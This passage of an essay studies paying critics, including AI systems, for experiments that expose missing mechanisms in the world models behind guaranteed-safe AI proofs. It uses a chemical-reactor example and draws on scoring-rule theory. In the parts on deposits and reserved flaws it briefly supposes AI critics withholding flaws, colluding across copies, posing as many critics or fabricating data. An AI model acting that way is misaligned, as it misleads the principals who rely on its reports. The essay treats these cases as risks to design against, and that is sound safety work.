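# Paying critics of AI world models for experiments that expose structural flaws

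## World models, structural flaws and why some criticisms cannot be checked directly

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which developers give an AI system a mathematical guarantee about its behaviour instead of relying on tests alone. The guarantee holds relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions change the world. If the world model leaves out a real mechanism, the system can be dangerous even if the proof contains no errors. One way to look for such omissions is to pay critics, who may be people or AI systems. A critic names an experiment for which its own account of the world and the official model predict different results, and the actual result determines the payment.

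### The guarantee and the model under it

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework with three components. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, for instance by capping the probability that someone comes to harm. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate can be a full proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Where neither is feasible, it can be an estimate that converges on the right answer as computation increases.

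Under the definition, the world model should cover every potential future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of covering too much. A footnote in the paper shows how doubt about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved a policy safe over n steps, the policy should be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, that lower bound is about 37%. The proof does not determine ε. Someone has to judge how good the model is to set that value, and a critic who suspects a missing mechanism is disputing that judgement.

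Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs of this sort apply only to simplified representations of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, accepts this but replies that a model need not be exact so long as it is sound, meaning that everything it implies is true. For example, a model can state that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without specifying the exact temperature. This answer deals well with imprecision but less well with omission, because a bound of 50 degrees is sound only if the model's makers allowed for everything that could push the temperature higher. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an account of an earlier plan by Dalrymple (who goes by "davidad"), concede that worst-case reasoning over many models helps with known unknowns but does not solve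 the problem of facts that nobody has thought of.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would grant if it worked:

- Level 0: there is no world model, and assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator serves as the world model.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, and people test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature.
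- Level 3: the world model is one or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: the world model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: there is again no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or control the operating environment. The paper doubts that this will work for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. It expects machines to produce the models for those systems, for example by having language models write probabilistic programs. Such models could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*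 instead recommends that AI assist human modellers, and warns against fully automating the work because the AI's mistakes or hidden aims would then pass into the model.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) examined 410 world models of games and open-ended situations, each a language model's first attempt. Of the 135 game models, 134 passed a mechanical validity check, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. In games the language models tended to invent structure, while in open-ended situations most of them left expected structure out. The test cases were symbolic and discrete, so the proportions may not carry over to physical systems, but the study's conclusion about planning does not depend on them. Safety quantities are computed on the world model, so a correct planner cannot make up for an error in it.

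### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, that grew out of this line of thought. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that would let an autonomous system act only within proven limits. Trust in the system was to rest on mathematical models of the deployment environment, written with AI help and audited by teams of people.

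ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the needed skills without a dedicated research team. Nora Ammann, who has taken over as programme director, wrote the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). In it, she moves the £18 million once meant for machine learning into an open-source toolkit for formal modelling and verification, and makes cybersecurity the first application. She also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow is less likely than before. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million, and a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications (software that controls physical processes) will not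 go ahead. The programme ends in late 2027.

The shift to software postpones the hardest modelling problems but still requires a model. For safe code translation, for instance, Dalrymple and colleagues include assumptions about what an attacker can do in the world model. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The new thesis calls for tools that help people find counterexamples and hidden assumptions, but it does not propose paying anyone to find them.

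### Wrong numbers and missing mechanisms

A world model can be wrong in its parameters, the adjustable numbers in its equations. If a pump delivers 9 litres a minute but the model's value is 10, better measurement can correct the value without changing the equations. A structural flaw is a missing or wrong variable, mechanism or causal link, which no choice of parameters can fix. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Adjusting the parameters in a model of the software would not have revealed these attacks, because the model did not include the hardware.

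Whether a flaw is structural or a wrong parameter value depends on which model is being considered. Once somebody adds the missing mechanism with an adjustable strength, the old model becomes the special case in which that strength is zero, and the dispute is then about the value of a parameter. The hard part is getting the mechanism considered, and deciding which of many suggested mechanisms are worth adding.

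Some criticisms of a model need no new evidence. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), a paper on grading AI answers that people struggle to check, defines a critique as a claim plus a "witness", something that lets a verifier evaluate the claim. The witness can be a counterexample, a violated constraint, a failing test or an internal contradiction. The critique is valid if the verifier upholds it within a fixed budget. Many criticisms of world models would fit this form. For example, two equations may contradict each other, or a simulated run may break the safety specification when the developer believed no run could.

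A mismatch with existing data can also be checked. *CriticAL* (2024) describes a system in which a language model looks for discrepancies between a scientific model and a dataset, and a hypothesis test determines whether each one is significant. *auto-psych* (2026) applies this method to the "incumbent" model in an automated psychology project. It instructs the AI critic to commit to its test statistics before running them, so that the critic cannot keep trying statistics until one gives a low p-value. "Incumbent model" is a useful name for any world model under criticism.

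A critic who says that a model lacks a mechanism often has no counterexample to show. Searching inside the incumbent model will not find one, because the model contains nothing that could produce it. Searching existing data will find one only if somebody collected data under conditions where the mechanism matters. The principal, meaning the party that runs the scheme and relies on the model, also cannot pay for criticisms just because they sound plausible. Every model omits nearly everything, so a critic paid per complaint could always find another omission to report.

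### A reactor whose catalyst decays

An invented example makes the problem concrete. It comes from industrial process control, one of the fields that Ammann lists as possible applications. An AI system controls the flow of feed into a chemical reactor, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction that gives off heat. Write c for the concentration of unreacted feed, F for the rate at which feed enters, k for the speed of the reaction with fresh catalyst, and a(t) for the catalyst's activity after t hours, with 1 meaning fresh. In a much simplified form,

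dc/dt = F − k·a(t)·c.

The incumbent model assumes constant activity, a(t) = 1. Under this assumption, the amount of unreacted feed settles at F/k, the reaction releases heat at a steady rate, and the verifier proves that the temperature stays within its limit for the whole run.

The critic says that the catalyst decays, with activity a(t) = exp(−0.05t), which halves about every 14 hours. If the reaction is fast compared with the decay, the level of unreacted feed follows F/(k·a(t)) and keeps rising. After 20 hours it is about 2.7 times the level in the incumbent model. The surplus feed releases heat when it reacts, so a disturbance that warms the reactor can make it react quickly, and the reactor may overheat. Adjusting k does not help for long. An engineer who refits k at hour 10 will cut it to 61% of its old value and match the plant at that moment, but the model will be wrong again at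 hour 20.

Suppose the only data come from the first hour of operation, and that each measurement of activity has a standard error of 0.05. The incumbent model predicts an activity of 1 at all times. The critic's account predicts the following:

| Hours of operation | Activity under the critic's account | Gap from the incumbent model | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
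| 5 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 12.6 |

If the errors follow a normal distribution, a reading at one hour that exactly matched the critic's prediction would favour the critic's account by a factor of only 1.6. An exact match at ten hours would favour it by a factor of more than ten trillion, although that figure should not be taken literally, because no real instrument's errors are understood that well. The one-hour record provides almost no evidence for the critic's account, but it also gives the principal no good reason to dismiss the complaint. The incumbent model's excellent performance on that record illustrates why *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe to rely on.

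As a second safeguard in the framework, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system while it runs and handing control to a backup when observations depart from the model. They add that simply switching off is unsafe for some systems. A reactor already full of unreacted feed might well be one of them, which is a reason to want the answer before deployment.

### The scheme in five steps

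Paying for experiments gives the critic a way to obtain the witness it lacks. Applied to the reactor, the scheme runs as follows.

1. **Criticism.** The critic identifies the suspected flaw: the model treats catalyst activity as constant, and it is not.
2. **Rival account.** The critic supplies an alternative description precise enough to yield predictions, here a(t) = exp(−0.05t).
3. **Named experiment.** The critic names a discriminating experiment, one for which the incumbent model and the rival account predict clearly different results. A laboratory could keep a small sample of catalyst at work for ten hours under plant conditions and then measure its activity. The incumbent model predicts 1.00 and the rival account 0.61. Before anyone runs the test, the parties fix a settlement rule, for example that a reading below 0.80 counts for the critic.
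4. **Run.** The principal, or a laboratory it trusts, carries out the experiment.
5. **Settlement.** The rule turns the reading into a payment. A critic who put down a deposit may lose it if the reading goes the other way.

A threshold of 0.80 is about four standard errors from either prediction, so measurement noise alone would seldom lead to paying the wrong side. Testing a small sample also avoids using the full reactor, where confirming the critic's fear could mean an accident.

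Nobody appears to have published this whole scheme for AI world models, but its parts are older, and most come from work on AI debate and automated science. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses a game in which two AI systems argue for competing answers before a judge, who gives more of the reward to the side with the stronger answer. In the formal version, the result of a single selected experiment informs the next step. The game therefore already combines competition for reward with an experiment, but the judge's verdict still decides who gains.

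The work most similar to the middle steps comes from psychology. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), two AI agents each advocate a theory and propose an experiment whose outcome their own theory should predict and the other should not. In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026), agents look for where the models' predictions diverge, propose experiments there and register predictions before the results come in. The system then uses the results to update its degrees of belief in each theory. That study drew its experimental results from a known cognitive model, so it tests the procedure under easier conditions than a chemical plant would offer. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) sets a stricter standard for predictions. Each competing account must include a concrete next step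 and an expected result, worded so that a different result would refute the account, and an account is dropped after two refutations.

Some proposals also offer rewards, but not specifically for experiments that expose structural flaws. *Traxia* (2026), a design for scientific publishing by AI agents, offers reputation bounties for work on open questions, which an agent collects when its submission passes review. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests prediction markets in which AI agents evaluate untested hypotheses, and warns that agents could coordinate to inflate an idea's standing or that someone could fabricate data. A scheme that pays based on experimental results would face at least the risk of fabricated data.

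People who accept all five steps can still disagree about what to pay for. The simplest view is that the critic should earn a reward when the experiment confirms its prediction rather than the incumbent model's. Others would pay for the information an experiment is expected to yield, whichever side the result favours. More sceptical people argue that no single test can show that a model's structure is wrong, because a surprising reading may come from a faulty instrument or some other mistaken background assumption. Some think the principal should act on a credible criticism without a test when testing would be slow, dangerous or impossible.

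## The case for paying when the experiment proves the critic right

If a critic is paid only when the experiment bears out their prediction, nobody has to judge whose argument is better, and it doesn't matter whether the critic is eloquent or obscure. The rule also gives critics a reason to look for results that should not occur if the incumbent model is right. The case for valuing such results above other evidence comes from the philosophy of science.

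### Risky predictions

In 1919 the philosopher Karl Popper told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, though he had not seen the child, and said he was confident because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper (1957), in *Science*, objects that Adler's theory could explain a man who drowns a child just as easily as a man who dies trying to save one. No behaviour could have counted against the theory, so the thousand cases that agreed with it gave it no support.

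Popper contrasts this with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars close to the sun should appear slightly shifted away from it. Astronomers could check this only during an eclipse, as Arthur Eddington's expedition did in 1919. Finding no shift would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded from such cases that a good theory forbids certain results, and that agreement with observation supports it only when the prediction was risky, meaning that people who did not hold the theory would have expected something else.

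In the reactor example, the critic's account rules out a catalyst activity near 1 after ten hours, and the incumbent model rules out one near 0.61, so a test at ten hours is risky for both sides. A critic who predicted only that "activity will vary" would risk nothing, and Popper compares such predictions to a soothsayer's. He mentions in a footnote that classical physics, with a suitable theory of light, could yield about half of Einstein's shift, so separating the two theories required measuring how far the stars moved. The threshold of 0.80 similarly separates the two predictions about the catalyst.

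Popper also warns that admirers of a refuted theory can always rescue it by adding an assumption after the fact. They can still do this if the settlement rule is fixed in advance, but the critic gets paid anyway.

### Betting on disputed claims

Robin Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, argues that universities and journals reward researchers for being popular with other insiders, when they should reward them for being right. Unlike Popper, he proposes using money to do this, by letting people bet on disputed scientific claims and treating the market odds as the current consensus. He cites a precedent from about 1651, when chemical physicians, whom the established doctors kept out of the medical schools, challenged those doctors to a trial. The two sides would divide 200 or 500 poor patients by lot, treat half each and count the funerals. Each side would stake 300 florins on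 the result.

Hanson's main example is Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift most geologists dismissed from 1915 until the 1960s. Hanson imagines Wegener offering a small bet at odds of 1 to 4, in effect claiming at least a 20% chance of being right. Rather than just ridicule him, his opponents would have had to accept that estimate or bet money to push the odds down. A critic who risks a deposit of 25 to win a reward of 100 is betting at the same odds.

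A real case in the paper concerns Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unorthodox theory of long-term weather cycles. He placed about 25 bets a month with the bookmaker William Hill, at odds based on the British weather service's figures, and won 80% of them over six months. William Hill adjusted its odds, but the weather service, which had no money at stake, went on ignoring him. The record does not prove Corbyn's theory, but it suggests that the party relying on a model should be the one that loses money when the model fails, because otherwise a critic can keep winning while the model stays the same.

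Hanson also describes how a payment could finance the experiment. In his hypothetical example, a foundation subsidises a market on the mass of the neutrino, so it doesn't have to choose a researcher or a method. The market price implies about a 4% chance that the mass exceeds a certain value. A laboratory spends $300,000 on a measurement that puts the chance at no more than 0.1%. It quietly bets against a high mass, publishes its result, waits for the price to fall and sells its bets for a gain of $400,000.

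The subsidy would fund an automated market-maker, a program that always offers to trade and sets its price based on its past trades. It loses money only to traders who move the price towards the eventual verdict. *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?* (Hanson, 1995) therefore calls its bankroll an "information prize". Hanson is confident that such prizes would lead to some relevant research, but leaves open whether they would be cheaper than other ways of funding it. Questions about a world model should suit the method better than many of Hanson's, because a ten-hour test settles the catalyst dispute, while geologists took half a century to settle the one over continental drift.

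### Learners that bet against each other

In 1997 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built a learning system around such bets. Its two learners agree on a computational experiment with a yes-or-no result, such as whether storage cell 15 contains the number 5 after a program runs until it interrupts itself. If they predict different answers, the system runs the experiment, gives the winner 1 point and takes 1 point from the loser. Either learner can refuse an experiment it does not expect to win.

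*Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) explains that this rewards questions that the opponent answers wrongly and with confidence. A question on which both learners agree earns nothing, and neither can expect to profit from one that both find unpredictable. Confident errors also matter most in a safety proof, because nobody guards against an event that the model confidently rules out. Schmidhuber (2010) adds that the games took computation into account, so a surprise was worth less if it required more computation.

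A 1990 system that rewarded a controller whenever a world model predicted badly shows why it helps to make the critic predict the result. Such a controller can get stuck watching white noise on a television, because the model will mispredict every frame forever. A critic that has to bet on the next frame gains nothing from the noise, since it cannot predict the frame either. This is a good reason to demand a rival account from a critic instead of paying for every prediction the model gets wrong.

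Herrmann and colleagues tested a simpler relative of the betting system. An agent moves through a two-dimensional space that contains a goal, while a fixed force field pushes it around. Each of the 30 runs had its own force field and goal position. A neural network called the controller designs each experiment by generating a smaller network, which steers the agent for up to 100 steps and then returns yes or no. Another network, the model, predicts the answer beforehand. The controller's reward grows with the model's error and shrinks by 0.1 for every step the experiment takes. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, but the training method gave the controller no information about where the goal was.

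Controllers rewarded for surprising the model reached the goal more often per step than random experiments did. Without that reward, the agent usually never reached it. The invented experiments averaged 22.9 steps and the random ones 50, so the researchers also tried random experiments averaging 20 steps, which did about as well as the longer random ones. As training continued, the controller's experiments grew longer despite the penalty, and the model predicted their results more accurately. Herrmann and colleagues think the controller was running out of short experiments that could still surprise the model.

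The result supports one part of the case for paying critics: a reward for surprising results can drive a search into areas that the model has not learned. It does not test the betting rule, because the controller made no prediction of its own and lost nothing when the model was right. The force field also contained no randomness, so the white-noise problem could not arise. The increasing length of the experiments suggests a practical difficulty as well. If critics find the easy flaws first, a fixed reward will stop attracting them once the next flaw costs more to find than the reward pays, and the principal could mistake their silence for evidence that the model is sound.

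### What the deposit does

Let R be the reward for winning, D the deposit that the critic loses otherwise, and p the critic's own probability of winning. If the test is certain to take place and the critic's effort costs nothing, the critic expects to gain

pR − (1 − p)D,

which is positive only when p > D/(R + D). With R = 100 and D = 25, the critic should propose a test only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 0.2. The principal can move this threshold. A higher deposit keeps out weak suspicions, and a lower one lets in more long shots, which may be worth having when a missed flaw could kill someone.

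The deposit, D, also has to deter baseless proposals, in which the critic has no reason to think the model is wrong and hopes for a lucky result. Suppose a sound model fails a test 5% of the time. In the reactor example, random measurement error would cause a false win only about three times in 100,000, so most of that 5% would come from problems like a spoiled sample or a badly calibrated instrument. On average, a critic making a baseless proposal would win 0.05 × 100 = 5 and lose 0.95 × D, so the proposal is profitable unless D exceeds 5.26. With a deposit of 25, the critic loses 18.75 on average.

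*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) analyses the same problem in drug regulation. A company pays $10 million for a trial that an ineffective drug passes 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average. Suppose there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and the trial detects 80% of the effective ones. If every company then runs a trial, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless. Similarly, if a critic's reward is too large relative to the deposit, most of the "proven" flaws in world models could be false. The deposit therefore helps ensure that a win is evidence of a real flaw, as well as protecting the principal's budget.

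The danger is greatest when weak evidence is enough to win a large prize. Bates and colleagues estimate what a company would gain by putting a placebo through three simplified versions of American drug approval, at a trial cost of $50 million. If approval is worth $10 billion, the company would lose about $44 million on average under a rule that requires success in two trials, but would gain $444 million on average under a looser rule that accepts success in either one.

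Their general solution is to limit the payment so that a participant with nothing to offer can never expect to get back more than it paid to enter. Payments that meet this condition are multiples of an e-value, a non-negative score whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the incumbent model is sound. A critic who stakes 25 and gets back 125 after a win receives five times the stake, so the condition holds as long as a sound model fails the test no more than one time in five. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) uses the same kind of payoff, with an up-front cost and a fixed reward for passing the test, but lets the participant choose from a menu of such contracts.

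Bates and colleagues assume that the company knows whether its drug works. A critic of a world model usually only suspects a flaw, so the deposit filters proposals by the critic's confidence, which can be misplaced. The deposit deters risk-averse critics from baseless proposals at least as strongly as it deters others, but it also keeps away some who have found real flaws.

Effort and delay raise the threshold further. Suppose that preparing a proposal costs the critic c, that the principal runs the test with probability q, and that the critic gets its deposit back if the test never happens. The proposal is then worth making only if

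p > (D + c/q)/(R + D).

With R = 100, D = 25 and c = 10, the critic needs at least a 0.28 chance of being right to break even if the test is certain to be run, 0.36 if there is a 50% chance it will be run, and 0.52 if there is a 25% chance. Critics will therefore avoid even serious flaws if only slow, expensive or dangerous tests could reveal them, because those tests are less likely to be run. The effort of writing a proposal also deters baseless ones, but much less so if the critic is an AI system that can write a plausible proposal for a few cents. In that case, the deposit has to provide more of the deterrence.

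### Repeated attempts

Someone who makes 20 baseless proposals against a sound model, each with a 5% chance of a false win, has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of collecting at least one payment. With a deposit of 25 on each proposal, they would lose 375 on average, so this is a bad way to earn money, but a competitor might still do it to discredit the model. Honest critics who suspect many different things would produce false wins at the same rate. A principal who treats any single win as proof of a flaw will therefore eventually change a correct model to fix a flaw it doesn't have.

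One remedy is to keep a running account. In *Testing by betting*, Shafer (2021) proposes that scientists report evidence as the outcome of a bet against a hypothesis. The strength of the evidence is the factor by which the bettor has multiplied its money. The bettor can carry its winnings from one test to the next without planning the whole series in advance. If the hypothesis is true and the bets are fair, an account that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however many tests the bettor tries. A principal who waits for the account to reach 20 before rebuilding the model therefore cuts the 64% to 5% or less.

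*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) turns such an account into a schedule of payments. The principal promises a sum for each evidence level the account reaches, and the account of a critic who has found no real flaw reaches level a with probability at most 1/a. For an entry fee of 25, the principal could promise 100 when the account first reaches 10 and another 1,500 when it first reaches 100. A critic without a real flaw would then expect to receive at most 100/10 + 1,500/100 = 25, which only covers the fee, and could not raise that limit by choosing when to stop. A critic with a real flaw can collect the first payment early and use it to continue experimenting.

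Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER in which language models design a series of tests and multiply the resulting scores. In one example, they tested whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune-system protein. The first test found nothing and halved the combined score to 0.5. The second raised it to 2.67, the third yielded no usable result, and the fourth raised it to 30.78. The first test's result stayed in the combined score and counted against the hypothesis. The error limit holds only if every test bears on the main question and the designer has not seen the data beforehand. The system relies partly on a language model to check relevance.

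A running account stops being effective if a critic can open a new one after each failure. Twenty accounts with one bet each bring back the original problem, and an AI system can easily pose as 20 critics. Identity checks would help. The principal can also average the accounts instead of looking at the best one, since an average of fair accounts is also a fair account.

### Paying by the logarithm

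With a fixed reward, a proposal shows only that the critic thinks its chance of being right is high enough to make proposing worthwhile. The principal would like to distinguish a critic who is 30% sure from one who is 95% sure, but both make the same proposal and receive the same payment if the experiment proves them right.

The obvious refinement is to pay in proportion to the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed result under the critic's claim divided by its probability under the incumbent model. Ramdas (2026) shows in *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* that this gives critics a reason to exaggerate. Suppose measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the incumbent model predicts 0, and the true effect is 1. A critic who claims an effect of size m expects a payment of e^m for each unit staked,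 which is 2.7 for the honest claim of 1, 7.4 for a claim of 2 and about 20 for a claim of 3. Critics can also profit by understating the noise. If the true effect is zero and the ratio is calculated with the critic's standard deviation, a critic who claims an effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8 expects about 1.55 for each unit staked, and so makes money on average from a baseless proposal.

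Paying the logarithm of the ratio removes the incentive to exaggerate. In the same example, the expected payment becomes m − m²/2, which is 0.5 for the honest claim of 1, 0 for a claim of 2 and −1.5 for a claim of 3. The logarithmic payment is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

In the catalyst example, the critic claims that activity will be below 0.8 at ten hours. The critic assigns this a probability of 0.9, while the incumbent model assigns it 0.05, allowing for spoiled samples and faulty instruments. If the claim proves true, the critic receives ln(0.9/0.05) = ln 18 = 2.89 units. If it proves false, the critic owes 2.25 units, since ln(0.1/0.95) = −2.25. Based on its own probability, the critic expects to gain 0.9 × 2.89 − 0.1 × 2.25 = 2.38 units. If the model's probability is correct, the critic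 would lose 1.99 units on average.

A critic whose true confidence is 0.6 would expect 1.14 from reporting 0.6 and 0.83 from reporting 0.9, so it does better by being honest. The two rules treat critics of different confidence as follows, assuming honest reports and ignoring effort.

| Critic's probability that activity is below 0.8 | Expected gain with R = 100, D = 25 | Expected gain with the logarithmic payment |
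|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −18.75 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −12.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | 50.00 | 1.14 |
| 0.90 | 87.50 | 2.38 |

The columns use different units, and the principal can choose how much money a logarithmic unit is worth, so only the pattern matters. Critics below 0.2 have no reason to take part under the fixed reward, while in principle every critic has one under the logarithmic payment, but it pays so little for a slight disagreement with the model that even a little effort would keep those critics out.

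The logarithmic payment puts no limit on a critic's losses. A critic who reports a probability of 0.99 owes 4.55 units if wrong, and one who reports certainty owes an infinite amount. The principal would have to cap the probabilities critics can report and collect a deposit large enough to cover the largest permitted loss. The incumbent model must also give a probability for the claim, and if it assigns zero probability to a result that then occurs, the principal could owe an unlimited amount. That risk may usefully discourage developers from overstating their certainty.

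Ramdas avoids negative payments altogether, so critics never owe anything beyond the entry cost. Under his contracts, a critic whose claim is baseless can't expect a profit, and reporting honestly is still the most profitable choice. He assumes that critics care only about their average earnings, that they report before the experiment, and that someone can verify the data. He considers deliberate manipulation of the data arguably impossible to handle.

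### What the principal learns from a win

If we assume for now that the instruments worked and the other auxiliary assumptions hold, a reading of 0.61 at ten hours refutes the incumbent model's prediction. It does not establish that the catalyst decays exponentially. Activity might fall in a straight line, reaching about 0.21 at 20 hours instead of the critic's 0.37. Or an impurity in the first batch of feed might have done the damage once, and activity would then stay at 0.61. A principal who simply copied the critic's formula into the world model could end up with a new proof as unreliable as the old one.

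Defenders of the rule can accept this. The proof that the reactor stays cool assumed constant activity, and it fails whichever of the three explanations is right. The principal has paid for a warning, which is useful even before anyone knows the correct replacement. In Popper's terms, the critic's account has survived a risky test, which gives it some credit but doesn't prove it true. It becomes one candidate for the next incumbent model, and other critics can challenge it. A test at 20 hours would distinguish all three explanations.

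This does affect how the principal should write the settlement rule. With a threshold of 0.80, the critic is paid for a reading of 0.20, even though that reading contradicts the critic's account almost as badly as it contradicts the incumbent model. The principal could pay only for readings close to the critic's prediction of 0.61, but critics would then have little reason to report a suspicion until they could predict an exact number. A principal worried about accidents would want to hear sooner. A sensible compromise is to pay a basic reward for any reading below 0.80 and a bonus for one near the predicted value.

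A win can also be irrelevant, as when a critic correctly predicts that the catalyst changes colour. Paying only for predictions about quantities that the safety proof depends on, such as temperature, reaction rate and catalyst activity, would prevent this. If a claim is worded vaguely, the parties may disagree about who won. Hanson suggests adding notes on the intended meaning of each term, and letting the judges declare a claim too vague to settle. Whoever wrote the claim could bet against that verdict, which would give them a reason to write clearly.

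Paying critics only when the experiment proves them right also means that they earn nothing for a well-designed test that the incumbent model passes, even though the principal has learned something from it. People who think this is a serious mistake would pay critics for the information instead.

### Flaws kept in reserve

A critic that is paid per win may try to get paid several times for the same discovery. It could propose testing the catalyst at five hours, then at ten, then at 20, and collect 100 for each test. Or it may know of several unrelated flaws and report them one at a time, perhaps hoping that the principal will raise the reward as flaws become harder to find. In the meantime, the principal keeps relying on a model that the critic knows is wrong.

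The logarithmic payment removes the gain from selling a single claim in instalments. Suppose the critic first moves the principal's probability from 0.05 to 0.3 and later from 0.3 to 0.9. If the claim proves true, the critic earns ln 6 + ln 3, which equals the ln 18 it would have earned by going straight to 0.9. Hanson made a similar point in 1995, in reply to a commentator who predicted that shrewd scientists would place their bets slowly to hide what they knew. He said that the market-maker can accept a trade of any size on the same terms as a series of small ones. The principal can deal with the repeated catalyst tests by updating the incumbent model after the first win, so that it pays the critic in later tests only for what is still in dispute.

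Neither measure helps with unrelated flaws, since each flaw earns a separate payment whenever the critic reports it. The usual answer is competition. Hanson concedes that people may withhold a discovery whose implications are unclear, but points out that someone else may find it in the meantime. If there is a 10% chance each month that another critic will report the flaw first, a reward of 100 is worth about 73 to a critic who plans to wait three months. Waiting makes sense only if the critic expects the reward to rise by more than 37%.

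That calculation depends on critics having real competitors. If all the critics are copies of one AI system, they may find the same flaws and settle on the same plan to withhold them. The principal could recruit critics from different developers, or announce that the reward for flaws in a given model will fall every month, so that even a critic without rivals would earn less by waiting.

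## The case for paying for informative experiments whatever the result

A critic who designs a good test of a sound model will usually lose its deposit under the win-based rule. Optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that studies which measurements are worth taking, gives a reason to treat such critics better. In this field, an experiment's value depends on what the principal could learn from all its possible results, including one that supports the incumbent model.

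Suppose the principal thinks there is a 15% chance that the catalyst decays, and that a test would detect decay 90% of the time if it occurs and give a false alarm 5% of the time if it doesn't. If the incumbent model passes the test, the chance of decay falls from 15% to 1.8%. Passed tests are one of the few sources of evidence that the world model a safety proof relies on is right.

Suppose the critic also puts the chance of decay at 15%. It would then win about 18% of the time, counting false alarms. With a reward of 100 and a deposit of 25, it needs to win 20% of the time to break even, so it has no reason to propose the test. Developers seldom deploy a model they think is probably wrong, so most models in use are probably right but not certain to be. If only winners earn anything, critics have little reason to test these models.

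### Expected information gain

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a way to measure, before an experiment, how much it is likely to teach. Let θ stand for what the experimenter wants to know, ξ for the design of the experiment and x for its result. The expected information gain is

EIG(ξ) = E[ H(p(θ)) − H(p(θ | x, ξ)) ],

where p(θ) is the experimenter's current belief, p(θ | x, ξ) is the belief after seeing the result, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is zero for someone who is certain, and one bit for someone who gives a yes-or-no question even odds. The E stands for an average over all the results that the experimenter thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, derive the same quantity from the logarithmic scoring rule. It is the average amount by which seeing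 the result would improve an honest forecaster's score.

Model-based optimal design usually assumes that the model's structure is correct and looks for measurements that allow its parameters to be estimated precisely. *A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design* (2026) gives the example of a drug whose concentration in the body changes rapidly during the first 24 hours. Different parameter values imply very different curves over that period, so samples taken then are informative, but samples taken two or more days after the dose are not.

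To look for a structural flaw, the experimenter can instead let θ represent which of two accounts is right. If the principal considers the incumbent model and the critic's account equally likely, measuring catalyst activity at one hour, with a standard error of 0.05, yields about 0.15 bits of information on average. Measuring it at ten hours yields almost the full bit.

The next table compares this measure with win-based pay for a test that settles the question completely, assuming the critic and the principal agree on the odds.

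| Chance that the critic's account is right | Expected information gain (bits) | Critic's expected gain with R = 100, D = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | −18.75 |
| 0.15 | 0.61 | −6.25 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 37.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.61 | 81.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 93.75 |

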